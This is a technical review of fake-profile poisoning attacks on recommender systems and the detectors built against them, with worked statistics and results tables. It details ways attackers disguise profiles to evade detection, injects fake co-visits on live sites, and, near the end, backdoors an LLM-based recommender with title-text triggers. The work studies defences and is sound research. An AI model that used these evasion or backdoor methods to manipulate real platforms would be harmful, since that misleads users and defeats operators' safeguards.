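PCA performed very well in tests on MovieLens 100K with an average attack and a poisoning ratio of 10%, and also when the attack mixed random, average and bandwagon profiles. PLSA found no more than 80% of the fake profiles, because it chose the wrong cluster about a fifth of the time. It also had trouble with weaker attacks, whose profiles tended to spread over several clusters.

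These results depend on information a platform does not have. Both methods take the number of accounts to remove as an input, and the experiments set it to the true number of fakes. A 10% attack on MovieLens 100K has 94 fakes. If the defender flags 94 accounts but the attack is only 1%, at least 85 of them belong to genuine users and precision cannot exceed 10%. If there is no attack, all 94 flagged accounts belong to genuine users.

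The ranking alone is not enough to tell whether an attack is under way, so the method is better suited to removing fake users after an attack has been detected than to detecting one. Mehta and co-authors also built a version of matrix factorisation that ignores suspicious users. They tested it with the number of ignored users set either to the exact number of fakes or to a fixed 7% of all users. On a site the size of MovieLens 100K, the 7% setting would exclude 66 accounts every time the model trains.

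Other detectors set the number of accounts to remove automatically. One of them runs when the system predicts a user's rating of an item. It splits the user's neighbours into two clusters and compares the clusters' average ratings of that item. If the averages are far enough apart, it treats the cluster with less variation as the attack and discards it. In a test with an attack designed to demote items, at least 75% of the neighbours it kept were genuine. But it also discarded many genuine neighbours, especially when the attack was small, and using it on a system not under attack increased the MAE by around 10%.

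UnRAP, an algorithm that adapts a measure from the study of gene expression, uses the target item to find a stopping point. It gives each user the score

$$H_v(u)=\frac{\sum_i (a_{u,i}-b_i)^2}{\sum_i a_{u,i}^2}$$

where $a_{u,i}$ is the user's rating of item *i* minus the user's own average, and $b_i$ is the item's average minus the overall average. The score is the share of a user's variation that the items' averages do not explain. UnRAP takes the ten users with the highest scores and looks for the item on which they deviate most, which it assumes is the target. It then slides a ten-user window down the ranking, one user at a time, until the deviations on that item within the window add up to zero. Finally, it drops any suspect who did not rate the target or who rated it in the other direction.

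This avoids guessing the number of fakes. UnRAP worked particularly well on mid-sized attacks, but it needs the first ten suspects to point to the right item. An attacker who copies the films' averages exactly makes the numerator almost zero for the filler items and may never reach the top of the list.

### Fakes that do not resemble one another

All these detectors rely on effective fake profiles having something in common besides the target. Cheng and Hurley (2009), in *Effective diverse and obfuscated attacks on model-based recommender systems*, argued that they need not. Earlier experiments had suggested that recommenders that first build a model, for example by clustering users, were harder to manipulate than those that compare users directly. Cheng and Hurley attributed this to the lack of attacks designed for model-based recommenders.

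Cheng and Hurley's attack targets recommenders that group similar users into clusters. Fake profiles that are all alike tend to end up in one cluster and have little influence on the others, so Cheng and Hurley made profiles with low pairwise similarity, which can spread across the clusters. On MovieLens, with a poisoning ratio of 5%, the diverse version of the average attack increased the number of predicted ratings of four stars or more by 40%, compared with about 10% for the ordinary version. Diversity made this attack both stronger and harder to detect.

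Low similarity among the fakes is not enough to evade the PCA detector, since an account that correlates with no one would also have small coefficients. Cheng and Hurley report that an attacker can easily disguise the diverse profiles to avoid PCA detection while keeping them effective. A related disguise is the average-over-popular attack, which uses the average template but picks its fillers only from the most popular items. Genuine users also mostly rate popular items, so the fake profiles overlap with theirs.

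In the example with two camps, suppose each of the ten fakes correlates at 0.2 with every genuine user, which is about the average correlation among genuine users. The similarity among the fakes stays at 0.2. Their coefficients in the leading component rise from 0 to about 0.096, slightly above the 0.095 of genuine users. Their coefficients in the component that contrasts the two camps are still zero, but so would be those of a genuine user with mixed tastes. On a real site, where users differ in how closely their ratings match other users' ratings, the fakes would no longer have the smallest totals.

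This disguise takes the attacker little effort, since the information it needs is often public. It also does little to weaken the attack, because the fake profiles get their influence from their overlap with genuine users.

### A detector fitted to the disguise

At the same conference, Hurley, Cheng and Zhang (2009) showed in *Statistical attack detection* that effective attacks can escape earlier detectors, including PCA. As a partial answer, they showed that a carefully designed statistical detector can find these attacks too.

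Their approach uses Neyman–Pearson theory, a standard way to choose between two explanations of the same data. The defender builds one statistical model of genuine profiles and another of fake ones. For a profile $x$, the defender calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{p_{\text{fake}}(x)}{p_{\text{genuine}}(x)}$$

and flags the profile if the ratio is above a threshold. If both models are correct, no other test has a higher detection rate at the same false alarm rate.

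Suppose a detector looks only at which films an account has rated and treats every choice as independent. If the most popular fifth of films receives 80% of genuine ratings but only 20% of random fillers, each popular film in a profile multiplies $L$ by 0.2/0.8, or 1/4, and each less popular film multiplies it by 4. A typical fake profile with 50 fillers has ten popular films and 40 others, so $L$ is $4^{30}$, or about a billion billion, which is high enough for almost any threshold to catch it.

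If the attacker switches to popular films only, the same detector gives $L=4^{-50}$ and rates the fake as more genuine than nearly every real user. The defender then has to replace the model of fake profiles with one in which all fillers are popular, so that each filler multiplies $L$ by 1/0.8, or 1.25. After 50 fillers, $L$ is about 70,000, and the detector can identify the fakes again because they have no obscure favourites. The attacker can respond by choosing 80% of the fillers from the popular fifth and 20% from the rest. Even with a model that matches this attack, every filler multiplies $L$ by 1, so the defender needs another kind of evidence.

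Hurley and co-authors very successfully detected random, average and bandwagon attacks using models fitted to a training set. For the average-over-popular attack, they modelled rating behaviour as a mixture of Gaussians, which treats the population as a mix of groups, each with a bell-shaped distribution. One version learned the groups from labelled profiles, and another inferred them from unlabelled data.

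The labelled version needs examples of the attack, which a platform may not have until after the attack has done damage. The unlabelled version still needs a statistical description that separates fake users from genuine ones. The designers also knew which disguise they were trying to detect, so these successes show that a known disguise can be detected, but not that the same detector would work on a new one.

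The paper leaves open whether an attack can be effective while its profiles are "statistically identical to genuine profiles". If so, no check on the profiles alone will detect such an attack.

### PCA against optimised attacks

The early tests used templates, and the 2016 suggestion concerned optimised attacks. *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* (Xie, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a PCA filter against optimised attacks, starting with three existing methods of optimising fake profiles, RevAdv, RAPU and DADA. An attacker who cannot see the platform's recommender optimises the profiles against a stand-in, so they may work less well on the real system. The paper's new method, SharpAP, shifts the stand-in's learned parameters in the direction that hurts the attack most, within a small limit, and then optimises the profiles against this harder version.

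Xie and colleagues ran the tests on MovieLens-1M. They kept only the five-star ratings and treated them as clicks, which left 6,014 users, 3,232 films and 226,310 interactions. They added 60 fake profiles, a poisoning ratio of 1%, and let each one click on at most 38 films, the average for a genuine user. The fake profiles promoted five films at a time. The hit ratio here is the share of genuine users who saw at least one of those five films in their top ten recommendations.

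Xie and colleagues measured this ratio with and without the filter for two recommenders, BPR and LightGCN. BPR learns to rank films a user has clicked above those they have not. LightGCN combines information from users and films connected in a network.

| Attack | BPR, no filter | BPR, PCA filter | LightGCN, no filter | LightGCN, PCA filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RevAdv | 1.25% | 1.21% | 1.86% | 1.84% |
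| RevAdv + SharpAP | 1.81% | 1.62% | 2.59% | 2.41% |
| RAPU | 1.21% | 1.18% | 1.91% | 1.86% |
| RAPU + SharpAP | 1.77% | 1.73% | 2.61% | 2.55% |
| DADA | 1.38% | 1.20% | 2.11% | 1.98% |
| DADA + SharpAP | 1.94% | 1.87% | 2.48% | 2.33% |

The filter lowered the hit ratio in all twelve comparisons, but only by 1% to 13% of its value, and by 5% on average. The largest reduction was 0.19 percentage points, while results for these two recommenders varied between runs by 0.1 to 0.7 points in related tests that counted the top 20 films. The exact sizes of the reductions therefore mean little, but their consistent direction suggests that the filter had some effect.

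These percentages understate the filter's effect on the attack, because some users would have seen the target films anyway. A fairer calculation is possible for a second set of tests, in which the attacks promoted popular films to women while trying to leave men's recommendations unchanged. Xie and colleagues measured the gap between the two groups' hit ratios. Without an attack, the gap was 1.12 percentage points for BPR and 3.51 for LightGCN. RevAdv with SharpAP widened BPR's gap to 3.62 points, and the filter reduced it to 2.54, removing 43% of the attack's effect. Across all twelve combinations of attack and recommender, the filter removed between 8% and 59% of the effect, with an average of 31%. These figures assume that filtering would not have changed the gap in clean data.

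In both sets of tests, every attack with SharpAP had a larger effect after filtering than the same attack without SharpAP had when unfiltered. An attacker could therefore more than offset the filter by optimising better, without adding any accounts.

Xie and colleagues also plotted the user vectors from LightGCN. RevAdv's fakes formed tight clusters, while SharpAP's were scattered among genuine users. They think this explains why SharpAP can evade defences. But the PCA filter was no more effective against the clustered fakes, cutting RevAdv's hit ratio on LightGCN by 1% and the SharpAP version's by 7%. A detector may miss fakes that are conspicuous only in a representation of the data it doesn't use.

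The tests measured the attacks' effect, not how many fake users the filter caught or how many genuine users it removed. Where the filter reduced that effect only slightly, it may have missed most of the 60 fakes, or caught many but left enough for the attack to work. Xie and colleagues also tested PamaCF, a defence that removes no accounts. It trains the recommender to withstand small disturbances to its learned vectors, adjusting the size of the disturbance for each user. PamaCF reduced the attacks' effect more than the PCA filter did in all 24 comparisons.

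## Checking which items occur together

A profile can look ordinary and still contain an odd combination of items. A defender can find such combinations by counting how many profiles contain both items of a pair and comparing that count with the number expected by chance. The check ignores ratings, so it works equally well on clicks and purchases, but it cannot distinguish an attack that promotes an item from one that demotes it.

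### Counts, lift and mutual information

Suppose a site has $N$ users, of whom $n_i$ have item *i* in their profiles, $n_j$ have item *j*, and $n_{ij}$ have both. The last number is the pair's co-occurrence count. If people chose the two items independently, about $n_in_j/N$ users would have both. Lift is the actual count divided by this expected one, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is its logarithm:

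$$\text{lift}(i,j)=\frac{N\,n_{ij}}{n_i\,n_j},\qquad \text{PMI}(i,j)=\log_2\text{lift}(i,j)$$

A lift of 1, or a PMI of 0, means that the items occur together as often as chance predicts. A new pair can have a lift below 1, so it is not necessarily suspicious. In the toy table of films P to T, the fake profile gave Q and T their first shared user. After that, five of the six accounts had rated Q and two had rated T, so chance predicts 1.67 shared users, and the pair's lift is only 0.6.

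Lift cannot exceed $N$ divided by the larger of $n_i$ and $n_j$. If a fifth of all users have an item, no pair that includes it can have a lift above 5. But if two items have only one user each, and it is the same person, their lift equals the number of users on the site. Large catalogues contain many items with only one or two users, so an alarm based on lift alone would go off constantly.

Full mutual information is less sensitive to such coincidences. It averages the logarithm over all four possibilities (a user has both items, only the first, only the second, or neither), weighting each by how often it occurs. Multiplying the result by $2N\ln 2$ gives a standard test statistic, $G$, which exceeds 3.8 about one time in twenty if the items are independent and the counts are not too small. The pair with a single shared user has a $G$ of about 20.

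### The same ten fakes on three pairs

Suppose a site has 10,000 users, and a rare item has 20 users while a popular one has 2,000. An attacker adds ten fake profiles, each containing both items of a pair. Before the attack, the number of users who have both items of each pair is what chance predicts, rounded to a whole number.

| Pair | Shared users, before and after | Chance prediction after the attack | Lift after | PMI after | $G$ after |
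|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and rare | 0 → 10 | 0.09 | 111 | 6.8 | 82 |
| Rare and popular | 4 → 14 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 10.7 |
| Popular and popular | 400 → 410 | 404 | 1.02 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

The ten fake users are easy to spot when both items are rare, because two rare items would almost never share even two users by chance. When both items are popular, the number of shared users typically varies by about 16 through chance, so ten more do not stand out.

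A pair of one popular and one rare item is harder to judge. If 20% of users have the popular item, the probability that at least 14 of the rare item's 30 users also have it by chance is about one in a thousand. But as with correlations, the defender has to check every pair, and 1,700 items form 1.4 million pairs. If all of them were like this one, more than a thousand would look equally unusual by chance.

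Genuine users who like one item often like related ones, so even the rare pair's lift of 111 does not prove an attack. If two volumes of an obscure trilogy have 30 readers each and 20 people have read both, their lift is 222. A defender needs to estimate which pairs genuine users would choose together, using the pair's history or information such as author and genre.

How often an attack pairs the target with the same item depends on its filler items. According to *Uplift Modeling for Target User Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2024), the older attack templates all aim to make the target occur together with selected items. If ten fake profiles each contain the target and 49 fillers chosen at random from 1,700 films, a given film appears with the target an average of only 0.3 times across the ten profiles, so no single pair stands out. A bandwagon attack pairs the target with best-sellers.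 A segmented attack pairs it with a group's favourites, which have fewer users overall, so the lift is higher.

### A test on profiles with an artificial link

The IndirectAD attack depends on co-occurrence more directly than any of these templates. Its fake profiles link the target item to a second item so that the recommender treats the two as related. A revised version of the IndirectAD paper tests whether a simple statistical detector can find the fake accounts.

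The detector scores each profile based on how often its items occur together across the site, averaged over all the pairs in the profile. The test used Amazon book reviews, with 21,965 users, 20,679 books and 172,066 interactions. The attacker had ten fake profiles at a poisoning ratio of 0.1% and five at 0.05%. These ratios are percentages of half the users, because the attacker had no access to the other half's data. Every fake profile contains the linked pair in the original attack, but only 70%, 50% or 30% do in the three relaxed versions.

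At 0.1%, the detector's AUC was between 0.61 and 0.72 across the versions. The original had the strongest effect on recommendations, and the 30% version was harder to detect. In a separate experiment with the same dataset and recommender, the original put the target item in the top 20 for 0.40% of randomly chosen target users, compared with none before the attack.

The paper reports both the effect and the AUC at 0.05%. The comparison attack, which is optimised but has no deliberate link, comes from *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020).

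| Attack with five fake profiles | Target users shown the item in their top 20 | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison attack | 0.15% ± 0.03 | 0.55 |
| IndirectAD, link in every fake | 0.19% ± 0.05 | 0.67 |
| IndirectAD, link in 70% | 0.27% ± 0.05 | 0.56 |
| IndirectAD, link in 50% | 0.20% ± 0.07 | 0.59 |
| IndirectAD, link in 30% | 0.20% ± 0.11 | 0.59 |

The effects are small. If a third of the site's users were targets, as in the paper's main set-up for random groups, 0.19% would be about 14 of 7,300 people.

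The differences in AUC mean little. With five fakes, the AUC is the average of five rankings, and moving one fake from the middle of the list to the top raises it by 0.1. A detector that assigned scores at random would typically get an AUC about 0.13 above or below 0.5, so every AUC in the table could have come from such a detector. With ten fakes, the typical error is 0.09, so an AUC of 0.72 is probably a real signal, but 0.61 may not be. The paper gives no error margins for the AUC because the detector always returns the same scores for the same data, but another set of fake profiles would give different scores.

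The 50% and 30% versions may be the same attack. With five profiles, 50% is 2.5 and 30% is 1.5, and a common rounding rule turns both into two. That would explain why their AUCs are identical to four decimal places.

The measured effects are also unstable. The separate experiment that gave 0.40% at the higher ratio gave only 0.01% at the lower one, compared with 0.19% in the table. On MovieLens, the 0.05% attack consisted of a single fake profile, which can add only one to the count of any pair. This attack reportedly raised the target's exposure under one recommender from 5.8% to 6.2%. But the paper's two baselines for that recommender, both measured without fake profiles, were 5.8% and 5.4%, so they differ by as much as the apparent gain.

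### Why the average hides the pair

One would expect a weak result from a detector that averages over pairs. The average user in the Amazon data has about eight books, which form 28 pairs. Suppose the detector uses raw counts, and a fake profile of that size contains the linked pair and 27 pairs that occur nowhere else. If all ten fakes contain the link, the profile's average is (10 + 27)/28, or 1.32, compared with 1 without the link. If only three of the ten contain it, those three score 1.07 and the rest score 1. Genuine readers of a popular series can easily score higher than these fakes.

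Even an AUC of 0.72 would be little practical use here. If genuine and fake scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of genuine users (220 accounts) would catch only about 7% of the fakes.

Scoring each profile by its most unusual pair would avoid the dilution, but it would also give high scores to fans of obscure trilogies. A defender could also rank the pairs themselves and inspect the accounts that contain the most unusual ones. The IndirectAD paper similarly recommends watching for sudden changes in co-occurrence, lift or PMI, especially for unpopular items, and checking whether groups of new accounts share unusual pairs. It tested neither idea, since the detector used a single snapshot of the data.

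Changes in the counts can reveal much more than the totals. In the mixed pair above, the rare item went from 20 users to 30. Over the whole history, its overlap with the popular item had a one-in-a-thousand probability of arising by chance. If the ten new users all arrived in the same week, the defender can test them alone. All ten have the popular item, which only 20% of users have. If people choose items independently, the probability of that is $0.2^{10}$, or about one in ten million, so a false alarm would be unlikely even across 1.4 million pairs.

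This advantage disappears if only three of the ten new profiles contain the link, because chance would produce at least three about a third of the time. The jump from 20 users to 30 would still be visible in the rare item's own count. The signal also weakens if the fake accounts arrive over several months.

Genuine events, such as a film adaptation or a discount on a bundle, can also make two items suddenly occur together more often. The recommender itself can raise a pair's co-occurrence count by showing one item beside the other, which leads more people to visit both.

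### A detector that ranked the fakes backwards

An earlier version of the IndirectAD paper tested a different defence, the detector proposed in *Catch the Black Sheep* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2015). It starts from a few suspicious reviews or ratings and spreads the suspicion to connected users and items, so it does not depend on a particular attack template. Its AUC against IndirectAD was never above 0.22, and the IndirectAD paper concludes that the attack is difficult to detect.

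The figure does not support that conclusion as it stands. An AUC of 0.22 is well below chance, so the scores did separate the fakes from most genuine users, but the detector consistently ranked the fakes as *less* suspicious. Reversing the ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, better than the co-occurrence detector ever achieved.

That information is harder to use, because a defender without labelled examples would not know to reverse the scores, and the usual order is correct for other attacks. In *Is There A Bottom Line for Poisoning?*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the same detector against seven types of attack on three datasets. Its detection rate ranged from 20% to 100%, and its false alarm rate never exceeded about 5%. Flagging both ends of the ranking would cover both kinds of attack but cause more false alarms.

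### Fake co-visits on live sites

Some recommenders use co-occurrence directly to choose what to show, so an attacker who changes the counts changes the recommendations. In 2017, Yang, Gong and Cai, in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, studied features such as "People who viewed this also viewed". Two items have a co-visit when the same person views both, on YouTube within one browser session. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of co-visits and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the items' total visits, the formulas that YouTube and Amazon had published were

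$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{w_i\,w_j}\quad\text{(YouTube)},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{w_i\,w_j}}\quad\text{(Amazon)}$$

YouTube's version is lift without the constant $N$. For the same number of co-visits, both formulas give less popular items a higher score. In the table of three pairs, the ten fakes give the two rare items a higher score than the two popular items under either formula, although 410 people share the popular ones. An attacker therefore needs few fakes to link unpopular items, but those links are also the easiest to see. YouTube reduced the problem by leaving out items below a minimum popularity.

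Using one computer, Yang and colleagues carried out the attacks on YouTube and promoted 20 videos within three weeks. On average, each video appeared in the recommendation lists of more than 200 others. The attacks also worked on eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, but on a smaller scale. Google researchers had by then described a deep-learning recommender for YouTube, and Yang and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on it.

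Most of the proposed defences make fake co-visits harder to produce or less effective:

- **Coarser popularity figures.** An attacker who knows how popular each item is wastes fewer visits. In a simulation, showing view counts only in ranges of 2,000 reduced the attack's effect by about 40%.
- **CAPTCHAs.** These slow an attacker down, although software or hired workers can solve them.
- **Limits for each account.** A platform can give more weight to registered users and cap how much each one adds to a pair's count. The attacker then needs many fake accounts, which other methods may detect.

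A fourth proposal is to raise an alarm when an unpopular item suddenly gains many co-visits with some other items, a check that the IndirectAD paper later recommended. Yang and colleagues did not test it because they had no data on when genuine visits occurred. Shopping platforms, which face the same problem with fake clicks, do have such data.

Success in later live tests varied by site. In *Understanding the Manipulation on Recommender Systems through Web Injection*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2019) tried for a week to link selected pairs of items through anonymous visits, so that one item would appear in the other's recommendations for all users. They succeeded with 7 of 100 pairs on YouTube, 15 of 50 on the Chinese shopping site Taobao, 41 of 50 on the Chinese app store 360 App Market, and none of 50 on Yelp.

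The YouTube results fit the formula. The videos that a target appeared beside averaged 75,700 views, compared with 2.4 million for all the videos tried. Popularity offered little protection on 360 App Market, where the successes averaged 14.3 million downloads, compared with 18.2 million overall. Zhang and colleagues think YouTube may have detected some of the fake visits, but the tests could not confirm this. Nor could they establish whether Yelp resisted the attack because of a detector or because its recommendations rely on other data.

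### Looking for accounts that share many items

Newer detectors use co-occurrence to find groups of accounts as well as odd pairs. *Inference of Suspicious Co-Visitation and Co-Rating Behaviors and Abnormality Forensics* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) uses association rules, which have the form "people who have A also have B", to build networks of co-visits and shared ratings. The method then searches these networks for suspicious points, based on their own properties and their connections. It does not require advance knowledge of the attack template.

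Tang, Wen and Wang found that one of their optimised attacks produced fake users who were hard to tell from genuine ones by the popularity of the items they clicked. But the fakes sometimes formed clusters in the vectors that a recommender had learned, so a defender who identifies a few can treat their neighbours as suspects.

Feng and colleagues link two users if they have rated at least ten of the same items. Many of these links arise by chance between genuine users, so their detector, STOP, removes weak links and separates lasting similarities from short bursts of coordinated activity. In tests with poisoning ratios of 0.35% to 1.65%, it found nearly all the fake users in almost every case, with false alarm rates of 1% or less. The main exception was an attack on the film site FilmTrust with six fake users, where it found 71% of them on average.

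Feng and colleagues also looked for the smallest attack that STOP could detect in data from 2,848 Douban users. With six fake profiles, STOP found all of them for every attack except AIA. With three, it found none from the AIA, CLeaR, bandwagon and random attacks. It found all three from AUSH and Leg-UP, which use neural networks to imitate genuine profiles, so realistic profiles were not necessarily harder to detect than random ones.

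Even with low false alarm rates, the method flags a fair number of genuine users. For the bandwagon attack with six fake accounts, the rate was 0.35%, or about ten genuine users. Only six of the sixteen flagged accounts were fake, so precision was 38%.

The rule of ten shared items suits long profiles. In the Douban test, each fake rated 1.36% of the 39,586 items, or about 540, while the average genuine user had rated 314. Two random sets of 540 items would share only about seven, too few for a link, which may help explain why STOP missed the three random fakes. A profile with fewer than ten items cannot have any links. The average user in the Amazon data has fewer than ten, so an attacker there could copy the typical profile length and never appear in the network.

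*Meet trick with trick* proposes METT, another detector for small and well-hidden attacks. It describes a further difficulty, which is that the defender often cannot tell which part of the catalogue the attacker is targeting. A check on pairs then has to cover every pair, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the catalogue's size. The 20,679 books in the Amazon test form 214 million pairs, so an event with a one-in-ten-million probability for each pair would still happen by chance in about 21 of them.

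## Checking overall accuracy on held-out data

A check on overall accuracy avoids the millions of comparisons that item pairs require, because it produces one number for each training run. It works like this:

1. Set aside some of the ratings, often a fifth, as a test set.
2. Train the recommender on the rest.
3. Forecast the ratings in the test set and average the errors, for example as the MAE.
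4. Compare the result with earlier training runs, and raise an alarm if accuracy has dropped by more than a chosen amount.

Designers of recommenders already use MAE to compare algorithms, as Lam and Riedl note, so the check adds little work. It also needs no assumptions about what a fake profile looks like. But because MAE is an average, it can hide a large change in a few ratings.

### Why a targeted attack barely moves the average

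Suppose the target item holds a share $w$ of the test ratings. If the attack increases the average error on those ratings by $g$ and the average error on all the others by $h$, then

$$\Delta\text{MAE}=w\,g+(1-w)\,h$$

If the target accounts for 50 of 100,000 test ratings and the error on each of those 50 grows by one point while all other errors stay the same, the MAE rises by 50/100,000, or 0.0005.

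Even that may be too high for an attack that changes the target item's predicted ratings by one point. If a user gave the item a 4 and the predicted rating rises from 3.5 to 4.5, the error is half a point both before and after. The attack can make predictions more accurate for users who like the item more than the model predicted.

Unpopular items are often the easiest to promote, but they have the fewest test ratings. One of the 22 films that Lam and Riedl attacked had no genuine ratings, so no genuine test rating could reveal a change in its predicted ratings.

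### How much accuracy varies without an attack

Surprise's *Getting Started*, the introduction to a software library for building recommenders, gives a typical result for matrix factorisation on MovieLens 100K. The example splits the ratings into five parts and uses each part in turn as the test set. The MAE ranges from 0.7341 to 0.7375, with a standard deviation of 0.0015, so a rise of 0.0005 is a third of a standard deviation.

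A defender could avoid some of this variation by always using the same test set. But *Where Do We Go From Here?* (2022), a paper on evaluating recommenders, also lists variation from tuning, from the training process and from individual predictions. Training involves random choices, such as the model's starting values and the order in which it processes the data. Rodriguez, Lesota and Tommasel (2026), in *Training seeds and model-selection stability in recommender-system evaluation*, warn that experimenters often use a single random seed (the number that fixes these choices) and assume that the choice of seed makes little difference.

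The effect of the seed depends on the model. *Beyond Semantic IDs* (2026) reports seven training runs of TIGER, a recommender that generates a code for each item it suggests, on MovieLens-1M. The share of hidden items that appeared in the top ten ranged from 28.4% to 30.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.72 percentage points. In *Performance Comparison of Session-based Recommendation Algorithms based on GNNs* (2023), changing only the seed moved one accuracy score between 0.159 and 0.250. At the other extreme, *LoopFM* (2026) reports five runs of a model on advertising data whose AUC of 0.5884 had a standard deviation of just 0.0004. (The AUC here measures how well the model ranks ads, not how well a detector ranks fake profiles.)

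A defender has to set the alarm threshold outside this normal range. For TIGER, a threshold two standard deviations below the average would miss any loss of less than about 5% of the model's accuracy. If the scores follow a bell curve, it would also flag about one clean run in 44, or about eight false alarms a year for a platform that retrains daily. Averaging four training runs would halve the standard deviation but take four times as much computing.

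A recommender can change many of the items it shows without changing its accuracy much. *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations* (2023) compared models trained twice with different seeds. The two versions of a model almost always differed by less than 1% in accuracy, but they ranked items quite differently.

### Lam and Riedl's 24 attacks

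Lam and Riedl tested directly whether attacks affect overall accuracy. In 24 experiments, they promoted and demoted films with 25, 50 or 100 fake users, using both templates and both recommenders. The 22 targets ranged from obscure films to long-standing favourites, and the most popular had 2,654 ratings. They measured the MAE before and after each attack by five-fold cross-validation, as in the Surprise example.

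The table below lists the results with 100 fake users. The fourth column shows how far, on average, predictions for the targets moved in the direction the attacker wanted.

| Recommender compares | Aim | Template | Forecast shift (points) | Top-40 appearances | Rise in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Promote | Average | 1.30 | +1,918% | 0.019 |
| Users | Promote | Random | 0.83 | +1,649% | 0.009 |
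| Users | Demote | Average | 0.96 | −75% | 0.023 |
| Users | Demote | Random | 0.76 | −32% | 0.010 |
| Items | Promote | Average | 0.47 | +117% | 0.010 |
| Items | Promote | Random | 0.07 | +229% | 0.004 |
| Items | Demote | Average | 0.36 | −71% | 0.014 |
| Items | Demote | Random | −0.09 | +333% | 0.004 |

The most effective promotion attack made the targets appear about twenty times as often but raised the MAE by only 0.019. No attack raised it by more than 0.023.

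The MAE was also a poor measure of an attack's effect. The random-template promotion under the user-based recommender increased the targets' appearances by 1,649%, but an alarm set at 0.010 would have missed it. The same alarm would have caught the average-template promotion under the item-based recommender, even though a typical top 40 contained less than one target afterward.

Smaller attacks were much harder to detect and nearly as effective. Just 25 average-template profiles, a poisoning ratio of 0.3%, raised the target items' predicted ratings by 1.03 points and their top-40 appearances by 1,286%, while the MAE rose by 0.006. Quadrupling the number of fake profiles tripled the rise in MAE but increased the shift in predicted ratings by only about a quarter.

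These experiments may overstate how visible a typical attack would be. The 22 target films had 10,010 of the 999,799 genuine ratings, or 1%. If the strongest promotion had increased the error on each of those ratings by the full 1.3 points, the MAE would have risen by 0.013. The other 0.006 of the increase must have come mostly from errors on other films. Each fake user rated nearly every film, so 100 of them added about 340,000 ratings, enough to disturb the forecasts for those other films too. An attacker with shorter profiles would probably disturb them less.

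Lam and Riedl had expected traditional accuracy measures to miss attacks, but they concluded that "insufficient evidence exists to support or reject this hypothesis". Some of the changes in MAE were as large as the improvements that researchers call significant when they compare algorithms. The 2005 paper by Burke, Mobasher and colleagues cited these experiments as showing that an effective attack need not noticeably reduce accuracy, which is a more definite conclusion than Lam and Riedl drew.

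Lam and Riedl did not report the normal variation, so it is unclear whether a rise of 0.019 would stand out. That rise is about 13 times the standard deviation in the Surprise example, but the example used a different algorithm and a smaller dataset. The smallest rise Lam and Riedl measured, 0.002, is close to that standard deviation.

They advised operators to "Watch Metrics, but Worry Anyway". A sharp change in MAE may reveal some attacks, but they expected that many effective ones would not visibly change it. They also noted that their own fake users would have been easy to catch by looking for accounts with unreasonably many ratings.

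### Measures that score a ranked list

MAE weights all predicted ratings equally, although most users see only the top of a recommendation list. Lam and Riedl therefore recommended judging attacks by their effect on the list. For example, the random-template promotion attack on the item-based recommender changed the target items' predicted ratings by less than a tenth of a point but more than tripled their appearances in top-40 lists.

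A defender can measure a recommender's accuracy by hiding the last item each user chose and checking whether it appears in that user's top ten recommendations. The share of users for whom it does is the hit ratio, or HR@10. A related measure, NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain), gives more credit when the hidden item ranks higher. With one hidden item per user, an item at rank $r$ scores $1/\log_2(r+1)$, which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.29 for tenth.

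Papers on attacks use the same two names for metrics of how often, and how high, the *target* appears. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports both this version and the one based on users' real choices. A defender who does not know the target can calculate only the second.

Top-ten hit rate, the share of users whose hidden item appears in their top ten recommendations, also understates the effect of a targeted attack. A promoted item that enters a user's list pushes the items below it down one place, so the hidden item drops out only if it was tenth. If hits are spread evenly over the ten places, a target that enters every user's list removes a tenth of the hits, and one that enters 4% of the lists removes only 0.4% of them.

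Results in *Spattack* match this calculation well. Three of the older attacks it tested on MovieLens-1M put the target in the top ten of every user who had not already seen it. The hit ratio fell from 7.83% to 7.15% in each case, a loss of 9% of the hits. NDCG fell by 18%, 15% and 9%. The smallest drop came from the attack that least often put the target in the top five, where it pushes more items down.

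NDCG can therefore be more sensitive to a target near the top of the list, but only if the attack reaches many users. Neither measure depends on which items fill the other nine places, so an attacker can replace one of them without lowering accuracy.

### Recent measurements on newer recommenders

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 report overall accuracy before and after a targeted attack. *Spattack* promotes items to one group of users in a neural recommender. The attacker controls some of the devices that train the recommender and sends false model updates instead of false ratings, so the attack is similar to data poisoning but not the same. Zhao and colleagues attack sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next choice from the order of earlier ones.

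Two other papers study backdoors, which promote an item only when a particular trigger is present. Ning, Fan and Li (2025), in *Exploring Backdoor Attack and Defense for LLM-empowered Recommendations*, attack LLaRA, a recommender built on a large language model. Their trigger is text in an item's title, and fake users choose items with that text. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *AlignPoison*, attack a recommender that generates item codes, as TIGER does. Their fake histories place the target right after a popular item, so that the recommender shows the target to genuine users who have just chosen the popular item.

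| Source | Recommender and data | Poisoned share | Overall accuracy | Effect on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Spattack* | Neural, MovieLens-1M | 0.1% of users | HR@10: 7.83% → 7.85% | In the top five of everyone in the chosen group |
| Zhao and colleagues | SASRec, Amazon beauty products | 1% of users | HR@10: 7.70% → 7.44% | In the top ten of 0.01% → 4.04% of users |
| Zhao and colleagues | SASRec, Amazon sports products | 1% of users | HR@10: 3.68% → 3.63% | In the top ten of 0.03% → 5.46% of users |
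| Ning and colleagues | LLaRA, MovieLens-1M | 1% of examples | First choice correct: 41.1% → 47.4% | Recommended in 96% of trials with the trigger |
| Zhang and colleagues | Generative, Amazon industrial products | 0.5% of histories | HR@10: 8% → 10% | Top-ten rate after the trigger up by 36.7 points |
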